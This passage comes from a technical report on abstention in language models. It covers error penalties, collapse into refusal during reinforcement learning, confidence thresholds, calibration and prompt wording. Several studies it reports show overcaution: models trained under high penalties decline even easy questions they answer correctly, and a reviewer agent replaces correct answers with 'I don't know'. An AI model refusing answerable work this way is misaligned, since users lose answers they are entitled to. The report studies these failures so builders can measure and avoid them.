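| 2.93 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 2 | at least 99% |

The model had declined 2% of the problems before training. Ideally, it would have declined more as the penalty rose, starting with those it solved least often. But below the critical penalty it kept answering most of the problems it should have declined, and at a penalty of 9.4 it declined even those it had solved in all eight attempts. Only the run at 2.93 shows some sorting by success rate, with the model declining 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1% of the rest.

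In the run at 2.93, the model kept answering because its accuracy improved in time. At first, answering lost points on average, so training favoured abstention. But the model was still attempting most problems and learning from the results, and within 40 steps its accuracy on attempted problems had passed the threshold of 0.75. After that, answering gained points on average. In the two runs at 9.4, accuracy reached only 0.80 and 0.77, well below the threshold of 0.90, and the models stopped attempting problems between steps 40 and 80.

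A model can also raise its accuracy on attempted problems by skipping the hard ones. Skipping can't explain much of the rise here, since accuracy also reached 0.79 in the runs at λ = 0.59, where the model skipped almost nothing.

A separate experiment in the paper tests whether a model keeps making attempts because its attempts improve. A 3-billion-parameter model had to judge whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. It could claim without proof that the statement followed and receive a guaranteed reward, or try to show that it did not follow and receive a larger reward if a checker accepted the attempt. In control runs, attempts received the larger reward at random. The average reward for an attempt was the same at the start, but better attempts did not raise it. The paper compares nine matched pairs of runs in which the guaranteed reward was initially higher than the average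 reward for an attempt. With the checker, the model kept making attempts in five runs, stopped in two and ended in between in two. With random rewards, it stopped in all nine.

A developer can therefore estimate the risk of collapse before training by measuring the model's accuracy p on the training questions and comparing λ with the critical penalty, p/(1 − p). The critical penalty is 1 for a model that gets half its attempts right and 9 for one that gets 90% right. In the paper's seven settings, no run below the critical penalty ended in collapse, and some runs slightly above it didn't either.

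If the intended penalty is above the critical value, the developer can start with a milder one and raise it once accuracy has improved. The paper tested a schedule like this on a harder version of the logic task. Three models trained on the final rewards from the start ended up making the honest attempt on 20% to 47% of the relevant problems, while three that first trained under more generous rewards did so on 78% to 82%. Nobody tried the schedule on the maths problems, where it would have had limits because an accuracy of 0.79 supports a penalty of about 3.8, far below 9.4.

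### Why the model does not recover

Once a model has stopped attempting questions, it has little to learn from. If it attempts a question 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight replies contain only abstentions. All the replies in such a group get a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. TIAR's adjustment doesn't help, because there is no success rate to calculate without attempts.

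Developers usually add a second force, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, known as a KL penalty. If the original model answered nearly everything, this penalty might be expected to pull the model back. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why the pull can fail. Let P be the probability of attempting a question, v its log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), and v₀ the log-odds in the original model. The expected reward is P × V. With a KL penalty of strength β, the combined push on v is

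P(1 − P) × [V − β(v − v₀)].

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both, and it is 0.25 when the model attempts half the questions and about 0.001 when it attempts one in a thousand. The reward and KL terms therefore shrink by the same proportion as attempts become rare.

A model can learn to abstain even on easy questions, where V is positive and the reward pushes v upwards. It uses the same parameters for all questions, so the push to abstain on hard ones can also lower the probability of answering easy ones. "I don't know" spreads in a similar way in ordinary fine-tuning.

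Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the median probability of attempting an easy question fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right. In control runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the drop.

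The 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as quickly. Its median probability of attempting an easy question stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and then returned to 1.0, although the average recovered only to 0.65. Collapse can therefore be temporary, but this recovery was observed in only one run, and the smaller model showed no sign of recovering in 8,000 steps. In all these runs, the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first word, so the results might differ for free-form abstentions.

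During a collapse, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart. A developer should therefore also track how often the model attempts a fixed set of known questions.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another distortion. Suppose one of eight replies is an attempt and the other seven are abstentions. After the division, the attempt's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. When attempts are rare, GRPO therefore trains the model as if λ were 1. At λ = 4.5, for example, the intended threshold is 0.82, but training would encourage rare attempts at any question the model gets right more than half the time. *Honesty Is a Race* left the division out, so this distortion did not cause the collapse on the maths problems. TruthRL keeps the division but uses λ = 1, where the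 distortion disappears.

This report has no comparable training run on a frontier model to draw on, but benchmark scores suggest that frontier models face the same risk as small ones. Che and colleagues counted at least 33 frontier models with negative scores on AA-Omniscience in 2025, even though the benchmark's penalty is only λ = 1. Training such a model on equally hard questions would initially push it towards abstaining. The best models of late 2026 have clearly positive scores, so they would be at less risk at the start of training on the same questions.

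### Training separate models at different penalties

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate copies of a model, each with a different penalty λ for wrong answers. They first used logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. At λ = 1, 2 and 5, Qwen3 1.7B reduced its wrong answers from about 15% to under 2%, mostly by declining hard puzzles. At λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around training step 80 but only about 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, it eventually declined every puzzle.

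The temporary spike at λ = 10 fits the account in *Honesty Is a Race*, where abstaining earns more reward than answering until accuracy has risen. Reply length may also have contributed. Before training, about a quarter of the replies to easy puzzles and 90% of those to hard ones ran past the length limit, and an unfinished reply received half the penalty of a wrong answer. Abstaining would have been attractive until the model learned to finish its reasoning in time.

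The second task was competition mathematics, with Qwen3.5 4B:

| Training penalty λ | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Training at λ = 1 reduced correct answers by 0.9 points and errors by 5.2 points, which is worthwhile at any penalty above about 0.2. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 reduced correct answers by another 1.8 points but errors by only 0.2 points. That is about nine correct answers lost for each error avoided, so the model trained at 1 is the better choice even when the actual penalty is 2. It is also slightly better than the model trained at 5 when the actual penalty is 5. These small differences may be noise, particularly since the researchers chose the best checkpoint from each training run using the same problems they report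 results on.

At λ = 10, correct answers fell by 25.6 points and errors by 8.7 compared with λ = 0. If the two models can solve the same problems, the model trained at λ = 10 would have correctly answered about 75% of the problems it declined. Despite the large loss of correct answers, declining these problems as a group is still right because 75% is below the 91% threshold.

A single model that adjusts to the penalty stated in its prompt would be more convenient than separate models for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by drawing the penalty, λ, at random for each problem. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 points between λ = 0 and λ = 10, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained at a constant λ of 3.6, the average of the random values, did slightly better. Training with random penalties seems to have taught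 the model mainly to suit the average penalty.

### Penalizing "I don't know" on answerable questions

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, took the opposite approach and penalized unnecessary abstention. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable, where the unanswerable ones had a false premise or lacked necessary information. The rewards depended on the label:

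- On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.
- On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explained what was missing. Any other reply earned 0.

The model doesn't see the labels. Let u be its probability that a question is unanswerable, p its chance of answering correctly if the question is answerable, and c the penalty for an unnecessary "I don't know". If the model can explain what is missing, abstaining earns u − (1 − u)c on average and answering earns (1 − u)p. Abstaining pays when

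u > (1 − u)(p + c).

For p = 0.5, the model should abstain only if u is above 1/3 without a penalty, above 1/2 at c = 0.5, and above 3/5 at c = 1. A larger penalty therefore requires the model to be more confident that the question has no answer before it abstains.

However, when a question clearly has an answer, u is near 0, and even a wild guess earns more than "I don't know". The reward teaches a model to detect defective questions, but encourages it to guess when it lacks the factual knowledge to answer.

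| Version | Answerable: correct | Wrong | Declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty (c = 0) | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| c = 0.5 | 57.1% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| c = 1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Compared with no penalty, a penalty of c = 1 raised correct answers on answerable questions by 11.1 points and errors by 4.7 points. By this measure, c = 1 is better if one error offsets fewer than about 2.4 correct answers. Setting c = 0.5 achieved most of the gain in correct answers with fewer errors, but the model also declined fewer unanswerable questions.

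Liang and colleagues conclude that training preserved performance on answerable questions, and the comparison with the starting model supports this. But the model trained without unanswerable questions (last row) got 67.5% of the answerable questions right, about 10 points more than the full version. Its error rate was also about 10 points higher, and it declined almost none of the unanswerable questions.

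Before applying reinforcement learning, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked examples, some of which ended in "I don't know". Fine-tuning alone brought the model to 55.4% correct answers and 27.3% wrong ones. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of correct answers by 1.8 percentage points and lowered the share of wrong answers by 4.9.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another way to prevent collapse is to remove the option to abstain during training, so the model attempts every question. Che and colleagues do this and reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately. Whoever deploys the model then chooses a confidence threshold and hides answers whose reported confidence is below it.

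The reward uses a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the highest expected score for reporting the true probability. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c now be the reported confidence. The Brier rule awards 1 − (Y − c)². If the answer has probability q of being correct, the expected score is

1 − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c².

The expected score's slope with respect to c is 2(q − c), so the score rises until c equals q and then falls. The slope is small only when the reported confidence is nearly accurate, whereas the gradient on a model that has almost stopped answering can be small even when the model should answer.

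Used alone, the Brier rule can reward a model for giving worse answers to hard questions and reporting lower confidence. A model that accurately reports a confidence of q scores 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.79 at q = 0.3 but 0.91 at q = 0.1. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward of α for each correct answer. With α above 1, better answers always raise the total. At α = 2, the totals are 1.39 for q = 0.3 and 1.11 for q = 0.1.

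Qwen2.5 1.5B answered every question, and with this reward its accuracy before any filtering rose from 43% to 69% across three runs. The share of answers confident enough to pass the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version ended with 94% accuracy and 98% of answers passing. These figures don't include the error rate among the answers that passed. The researchers also read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the results don't show that the model could state its confidence accurately in words.

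In a different comparison, mathematics models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on penalties did better overall than a model trained with RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues that combines a reward for correct answers with a Brier score for confidence stated in words. The two approaches did equally well at λ = 0, and the penalty-trained models scored higher at every other penalty.

The starting conditions may explain much of the disagreement. The mathematics model trained at λ = 0 got 88.5% of its answers right. At that accuracy, answering every question gains points on average until the penalty reaches about 7.7, so most of those runs were in little danger of collapse. Che and colleagues chose questions on which answering everything would lose points. A penalty is therefore reasonable for a model that already gets most of its training questions right, but a separate confidence score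 is safer when the questions are hard or the intended penalty is high.

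## Choosing a confidence threshold

A threshold of λ/(1 + λ) for showing a model's answers is right only if the confidence score is calibrated for the questions users ask, so a builder has to test the score's calibration on those questions first.

### Setting the threshold

1. Choose a confidence score. Common choices are the agreement among several sampled answers and P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.
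2. Collect labelled questions from the intended use, meaning questions with known answers that resemble the ones real users will ask. Make the model answer all of them and grade the answers.
3. Sort the answers by score. For each possible threshold, count the correct and wrong answers above it, and plot one count against the other.
4. Fix the error penalty λ or the highest acceptable error rate.
5. Given a penalty, pick the threshold with the highest value of correct answers minus λ times wrong answers. Given a target error rate, pick the lowest threshold that meets it.
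6. Recheck the threshold on new labelled questions. A threshold that looked best on one sample will usually do somewhat worse on the next.

Applying the rule to a raw score can let through many wrong answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used P(True) to filter the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3 14B at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On average, 71% of answers to TriviaQA questions passed with the raw score, and 36% of those were wrong. After calibration on 500 labelled questions, 20% passed, and 23% of those were wrong.

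Even after calibration, the score was not good enough for the stricter threshold of 0.85, where the filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers. A filter using a better score, described below, released about 420 of the same 2,000 answers at 0.85, and 89% of those were right. The first filter made no errors there, so a builder who looked only at its error rate would not have noticed that it withheld hundreds of correct answers.

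Yona and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve from step 3. An AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, and a lower error rate at a single threshold may only mean that the model answered fewer questions. A new method is better if it keeps more correct answers at the same error rate.

### The utility tax

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, to estimate how many correct answers a model would have to discard to meet a strict error target. They drew confidence scores for correct and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then calibrated the scores almost perfectly. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

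The 5% is a share of all questions, including the declined ones. For 1,000 questions, the model gives 750 correct and 250 wrong answers without a threshold, and about 360 correct and 50 wrong with one. It declines the other 590, although it would have got 390 of them right. Of the 410 answers that users still see, 50 (12%) are wrong. If the 5% target applied only to the answers shown, the same score distributions would leave only about 20 correct answers and 1 wrong one.

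Reaching the 5% target discards fewer correct answers when the confidence score better separates them from incorrect ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it discards about 28% of correct answers, leaving 540. That share drops below 5% only when the AUROC is at least 0.95.

The two distributions also determine the best threshold for each penalty in the 0.71 case:

| Error penalty λ | Threshold | Correct answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Declined |
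|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 723 | 200 | 77 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 527 | 99 | 374 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 84 | 7 | 909 |

The 5% target corresponds to a threshold of about 0.82, or an error penalty of about 4.6. Someone who sets that target because it sounds reasonable implicitly treats one wrong answer as cancelling four or five correct ones. If the error penalty is λ = 3, the target is too strict, since it scores 360 − 150 = 210 points while a threshold of 0.75 scores 230.

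Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, according to Yona and colleagues. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. The best score for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. These models are old, so a builder should measure the AUROC of the model in use.

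### Why a good threshold is hard to find and keep

The first difficulty is a shortage of labelled errors. In the simulation, about 49 wrong answers per 1,000 questions have a confidence between 0.75 and 0.82. A builder with 200 labelled questions would have only about ten such errors to help choose between those two thresholds. A small sample also makes the final check imprecise. If 100 answers pass the threshold and 5 are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 2% to 11%.

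Moon measured how the number of labelled questions used to calibrate P(True) affects the filter's score for OLMo 3 7B at λ = 3. With 100 labels, the filter scored −0.042 points per question, slightly worse than declining everything. It scored +0.023 with 200 labels and +0.036 with 2,540. The first few hundred labels therefore matter most, at least for this model and this simple kind of calibration.

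A second difficulty is that the same score can mean different things in different subjects. Here is an invented example with 800 questions and λ = 3, so the threshold is 0.75:

| Subject | Score | Questions | Correct when forced | Decision at 0.75 | Points if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.8 | 200 | 190 | Answer | +160 |
| Geography | 0.6 | 200 | 170 | Decline | +80 |
| Medieval history | 0.8 | 200 | 130 | Answer | −80 |
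| Medieval history | 0.6 | 200 | 70 | Decline | −320 |

Across both subjects combined, the score is perfectly calibrated: 320 of the 400 answers with a score of 0.8 are correct, as are 240 of the 400 with a score of 0.6. But the model over-abstains in geography, where it declines 200 questions it would answer with 85% accuracy, and under-abstains in medieval history, where it answers 200 questions with only 65% accuracy. With the single threshold, the model earns 80 points. If the score were calibrated separately for each subject, the model would answer all of the geography questions and none of the history questions, earning 240 points from the same number of answers.

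Separate calibration requires labels for every subject, and builders often have them for only one. Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the filter answered 29% of the questions and scored below a model that never answers. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the filter cautious instead, though it still gained points at a threshold of 0.5. Calibrating on one set of questions and deploying on another therefore tends to produce too many errors if the new questions are harder and too many abstentions if they are easier.

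Model updates can also shift the scores. Moon compared successive training stages in four families of open models. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the models' average overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 points, while their accuracy hardly changed. Discrimination hardly changed either, so recalibrating would have fixed most of the problem. A builder who kept the old threshold on the raw score would have released more answers, even though the model was no more accurate. Steps 2 to 6 are worth repeating after an update, even if accuracy stays the same.

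Users differ in how much an error harms them. In the simulation, a threshold of 0.75 gives a user with λ = 1 a score of 428, compared with 523 at the threshold that suits them. At 0.75, a user with λ = 9 scores −364, far worse than if the model answered nothing. With calibrated confidence scores, a developer can offer each group its own threshold without changing the model.

### Putting the threshold inside the model or outside it

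Developers can use reinforcement learning to teach a model to apply a confidence threshold itself, or they can leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared the two approaches on Qwen3 14B. It used TriviaQA for training and tested both approaches at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement-learning runs had not used.

The best-performing filter was a learned selector. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 training questions, and a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters learned to predict which of these 8,000 answers were correct. Calibrating its predictions on another 500 questions turned them into probabilities. The next table uses the paper's scale, on which abstaining scores 0.

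| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

The selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter and made fewer errors per answer, so it improved the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.852, up from 0.779. Extra labels alone cannot explain the gain, because recalibrating P(True) with the same 8,000 labels did not improve it.

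The reinforcement-learning results varied too much between runs to show that any variant helped. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only 2 percentage points in the best variant, while the selector's share fell from about 41% to 21%. However, each reinforcement-learning run trained on 504 questions, a quarter as many as the selector, although the twelve runs took 24 hours in total and the three selector runs took 2 hours.

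A larger experiment had more favourable results for training. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained single models on 30,000 questions, with a different target accuracy stated in each prompt. They found that earlier attempts had failed partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which, as described above, can erase the size of the penalty, so they removed the division.

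A second problem is that the penalty for a wrong answer, which is 9 at a target of 0.9, grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so a few prompts with high targets can dominate training. Multiplying all the rewards for a target p by 1 − p caps the penalty at 1 without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. But if every reply in a group attempts an answer, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is 1 at every target, so the model learns nothing about the target from that group. He and colleagues started training without the scaling and phased it in.

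As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate over eight test sets rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%. A version trained with fully scaled rewards from the start did not learn to distinguish the targets. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also used fully scaled rewards throughout, which may help explain why its trained models barely reacted to the threshold.

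Even the successful model fell short of the strictest target on average, and it did much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, where it got only 5% of questions right when forced to answer, its accuracy on attempted questions fell short of the target by an average of 38 points. The largest possible average shortfall was 45 points. A 30-billion-parameter version fell short by 37 points on the same benchmark.

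He and colleagues also compared their trained-in threshold with an outside filter applied to the confidence that an RLCR-trained model stated. The outside filter scored higher with the smaller model (0.235 points per question against 0.214), but the trained-in threshold scored higher with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). The RLCR-trained model stated confidence only in multiples of 0.1, so the filter had only a few useful settings, whereas the trained-in version responded to threshold changes of 0.01 on competition maths.

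Irrelevant wording can also change how a model applies a threshold it was trained to follow. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At an unseen threshold of 0.3, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 93%. After training on four thresholds instead of two, the model answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should, but the same sentence still undid the abstention.

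For most builders, a threshold applied outside the model is the safer choice. They can inspect it, change it without retraining, and set it separately for each subject or user. It needs labelled questions and usually an extra scoring step for each answer. Training the threshold into the model makes more sense when users must set their own target in the prompt and the developer has the resources for large-scale training.

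### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that benchmark questions state the penalty for a wrong answer. Their suggested wording begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the points for a correct answer, a wrong one and "I don't know". One of their examples has a misprint, giving the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3.

If the question doesn't state a confidence threshold, no single model is best, because a cautious model does better when wrong answers are penalized heavily and a bold one does better when the penalty is mild. If the question does state a threshold, the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds it, whatever the threshold is. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

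A 2026 study tested stated confidence thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. All four models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, each model scored below zero, so it would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard against errors, in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy. When the scoring rule was stated, it improved their scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the penalty can therefore reward developers for reducing errors, even if current models respond to it imperfectly.

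Smaller open models mostly did not follow the threshold. Across the twelve model versions that Moon tested, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. In the most erratic version, no fixed set of beliefs could justify the decisions on 40% of questions.

Poor confidence estimates do not fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers without help, the same rise in the threshold increased their abstention rates by only about 3 points.

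A builder can also estimate the threshold a model applies when the prompt doesn't state one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fits a curve for the probability of abstaining, given the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. The curve's position gives the implicit threshold, and its steepness indicates how consistently the model applies it. If the implicit threshold barely changes when the prompt states a new one, the builder needs a filter outside the model.

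### Whether the tax is fundamental

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never be able to separate all their correct answers from their errors. They point out that classifiers trained to detect true statements from a model's internal activity often fail on new kinds of statement, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to confess misbehaviour learned to report deliberate violations but not factual errors. The models presumably had no internal sign of those errors, in which case no confidence threshold could filter them out.

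A mathematical proof shows that, in one setting, a program can avoid all errors only by abstaining on some questions that have answers. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers a program that should say "yes" to statements provable from a set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic and "no" to statements the axioms refute. It may abstain on everything else. The program could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time, but some statements have neither, and it has no general way to determine when to stop. By a classical theorem, no program that always finishes can answer every provable and every refutable statement correctly, so one that never makes an error must abstain on some of them.

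This result has little bearing on a chatbot's knowledge of facts about rivers or birthdays. Imamura describes it as a worst-case theorem that does not estimate how often real models err. It also depends on an infinite supply of statements. A program could store the answers to any finite list of factual questions, so the theorem does not imply an unavoidable loss in performance on them.

In its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This does not conflict with Yona and colleagues' argument, which is about how many correct answers the model loses by abstaining.

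The more serious objection is that models already contain better signals of truth than current methods extract. The learned selector for Qwen3 14B supports this objection, since it improved the scoring without changing the answers. Its improved ranking carried over to new questions better than its calibration did. On Natural Questions, which it had not trained on, its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.648 for P(True), but 34% of the answers it released at a threshold of 0.85 were graded wrong, when that threshold allows at most 15%. Some of those answers were actually correct, but fixing the grades that a human reviewer checked did not bring the average score above zero.

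Reading a model's internal activity can help even more in mathematics. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict, while a model was still working on a problem, whether its final answer would be correct. Microsoft's Phi-3 got 16% of a set of olympiad problems right. When the network stopped all but the most promising 10% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for earlier methods. But out of 1,000 problems, that means showing 64 correct answers and stopping 96 attempts that would have been correct. The result may not apply to factual recall, because a faulty chain of reasoning may leave more signs of error than a misremembered date.

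Yona and colleagues reply that better detectors would have to work across the whole range of obscure facts, and they doubt that models represent truth uniformly enough for that. The earlier experiments on association-based errors support this doubt, because the model's internal representations of those errors closely resembled those of known facts.

Results from late 2026 suggest that the best models lose fewer correct answers by abstaining than the older AUROCs imply. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Suppose it would get 68% right if forced to answer everything, matching Claude Fable 5.1. Abstaining would then lose it about one in seven correct answers and prevent about 27 of 32 potential errors per 100 questions. If a higher confidence score always means a better chance of being right, that implies an AUROC of at least 0.86. If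 Carbon could get 77% right when forced, it would be losing nearly a quarter of its correct answers, and the AUROC could be as low as 0.78.

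## Prompts, retrieved documents and internal steering

A threshold outside the model hides answers the model has already written. A developer can change whether the model writes an answer at all, without retraining it, by editing the instructions in the prompt, changing the documents supplied with the question, or directly altering the model's internal activity. Instructions and documents can also make a deployed model more cautious than its developer intended.

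### What an "I don't know" instruction costs

The simplest way to make a model abstain is to include an instruction in the prompt. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* tested this on models it had not fine-tuned by adding "if you don't know the answer, only reply with 'I don't know'" to each trivia question. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's correct answers fell from 66.8% to 53.9% and its errors from 33.2% to 20.8%, a loss of 1.04 correct answers for each error avoided.

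That ratio is also the break-even penalty, so the instruction improves the score only if λ is above 1.04. The same calculation works for the paper's other tests. The last column gives the ratio for a model that declined questions at random, which is its original correct answers divided by its original errors.

| Model and test | Change in correct | Change in wrong | Correct answers lost per error avoided | If declining at random |
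|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | −9.2 | −13.9 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | −9.5 | −10.3 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | −17.0 | −24.3 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | −8.5 | −32.1 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | −16.8 | −16.1 | 1.04 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | −15.3 | −5.1 | 3.00 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | −12.9 | −12.4 | 1.04 | 2.01 |
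| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | −9.2 | −21.1 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The models always did better than chance at choosing which questions to decline, but the number of correct answers they lost per error avoided varied widely. For Llama 3, the instruction worked well on Natural Questions but poorly on ARC-Challenge, where the model lost three correct answers for each error avoided. The instruction doesn't define "know", so the developer can't control the threshold for declining. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" sacrificed far fewer correct answers on the multiple-choice tests, where Llama 3 lost 0.25 per error avoided on MMLU and 0.36 on ARC-Challenge. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 lost about as many with fine-tuning as with the instruction (1.07 per error avoided), and on Natural Questions it lost more with fine-tuning (0.68).

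An instruction can also make a model decline to answer when the answer is in the prompt. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave OpenAI models 50 items, ten of which were answerable from the supplied text. GPT-4o answered all ten correctly without an abstention instruction, but declined one of them when told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 2% to 40%, so ten items are too few to establish how often this happens.

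The instruction looks good on those 50 items because it also stopped GPT-4o from answering 15 of the 40 unanswerable ones. Most real services have a different mix of questions. If 950 of 1,000 questions were answerable and the same rates held, the instruction would lose 95 correct answers and prevent about 19 wrong ones. The one-in-ten rate of lost correct answers is too uncertain for a forecast, but the calculation shows why a test made up mostly of unanswerable questions makes a cautious prompt look better than it is.

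Hintsanen also tried a gate outside the model, which blocks a reply when a combined score is too low. The score reflects how far repeated answers agree, whether the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased, and how many of the answer's words come from the supplied text. The gate blocked none of the ten answerable items but let GPT-4o answer seven of ten items whose sources contradicted each other. When either the instruction or the gate could block a reply, the mistaken abstention came back. Combining safeguards this way adds together their unnecessary abstentions as well as their benefits.

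### Stronger wording and checking steps

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested stronger prompt wording on models that read images as well as text. They made nearly half of a set of exam questions with pictures unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image or adding a contradiction. One prompt only allowed the models to abstain, while the other included a warning of consequences for wrong answers.

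| Model | Answerable: correct, mild prompt | Answerable: correct, strong prompt | Unanswerable: declined, mild prompt | Unanswerable: declined, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 59.7% | 1.2% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 | 68.3% | 61.8% | 4.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 50.0% | 47.3% | 4.0% | 18.2% |

Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so only GPT-5's loss stands out. Whether the strong prompt is worth that loss depends on what share of questions have no answer. Based only on the changes in the table, the prompt gives GPT-5 a net gain if more than about one question in six is unanswerable at λ = 1, or more than about one in sixteen at λ = 3.

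Other parts of a prompt can have the same effect. When Madhusudhan and colleagues kept the mild prompt but asked GPT-5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model got 62.8% of the answerable questions right and declined 39.0% of the unanswerable ones. A developer who adds a confidence field to the output format may therefore make the model more cautious without meaning to.

A checking step can reduce correct answers far more. In another set-up, a second Claude agent reviewed each answer and could replace it with "I don't know". Correct answers on the answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%, and the overall abstention rate implies that the system declined about half of those questions. It also declined 82.9% of the unanswerable questions, so testing only those would have made the reviewer look successful.

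### Documents that lack the answer

Many deployed systems search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search returns the wrong passages, a model may decline a question it could have answered without them.

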